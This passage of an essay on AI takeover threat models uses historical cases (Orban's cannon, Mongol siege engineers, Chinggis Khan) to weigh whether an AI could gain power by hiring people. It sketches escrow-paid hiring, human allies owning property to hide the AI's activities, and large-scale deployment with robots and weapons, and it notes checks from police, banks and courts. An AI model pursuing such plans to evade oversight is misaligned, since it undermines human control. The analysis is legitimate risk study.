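However, hiring does not require force. Orban went to Mehmed because the pay was better. An AI with money can similarly hire people through a website, and if the site holds the payment until the job is finished, the worker does not have to trust the AI to pay. The AI also does not need to learn the worker's craft, just as Mongol horsemen did not need to learn siege engineering.

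This answers the objection only in part, because armies also protected the people who worked for them. Constantine XI could not send men to Edirne to arrest Orban. The police can arrest someone who works for an AI, and a bank can freeze the account used to pay them. The AI would also have little chance of suing a worker who took the money and did nothing. Until it had its own territory or a government willing to shelter it, an AI would depend on the banks, courts and companies of the society it was working against. Karnofsky suggests that human allies could own the property, which would help hide the AI's activities but do little to protect them once someone found out.

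Conquerors also recruited specialists to fill gaps in armies that were otherwise strong. The engineers Ala al-Din and Isma'il were useful at Xiangyang with their trebuchet because tens of thousands of soldiers and a fleet already surrounded the city. An AI that started with only a server and some money would need people for almost every physical part of its plan, not just to supply one missing skill.

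But an AI might already be strong when it starts recruiting people. Karnofsky expects companies to run huge numbers of AIs because it is profitable, and perhaps to put them in charge of robots and weapons. An AI in that position would be more like Chinggis Khan in 1211, who was already strong in most ways but lacked a few things that other people could supply.
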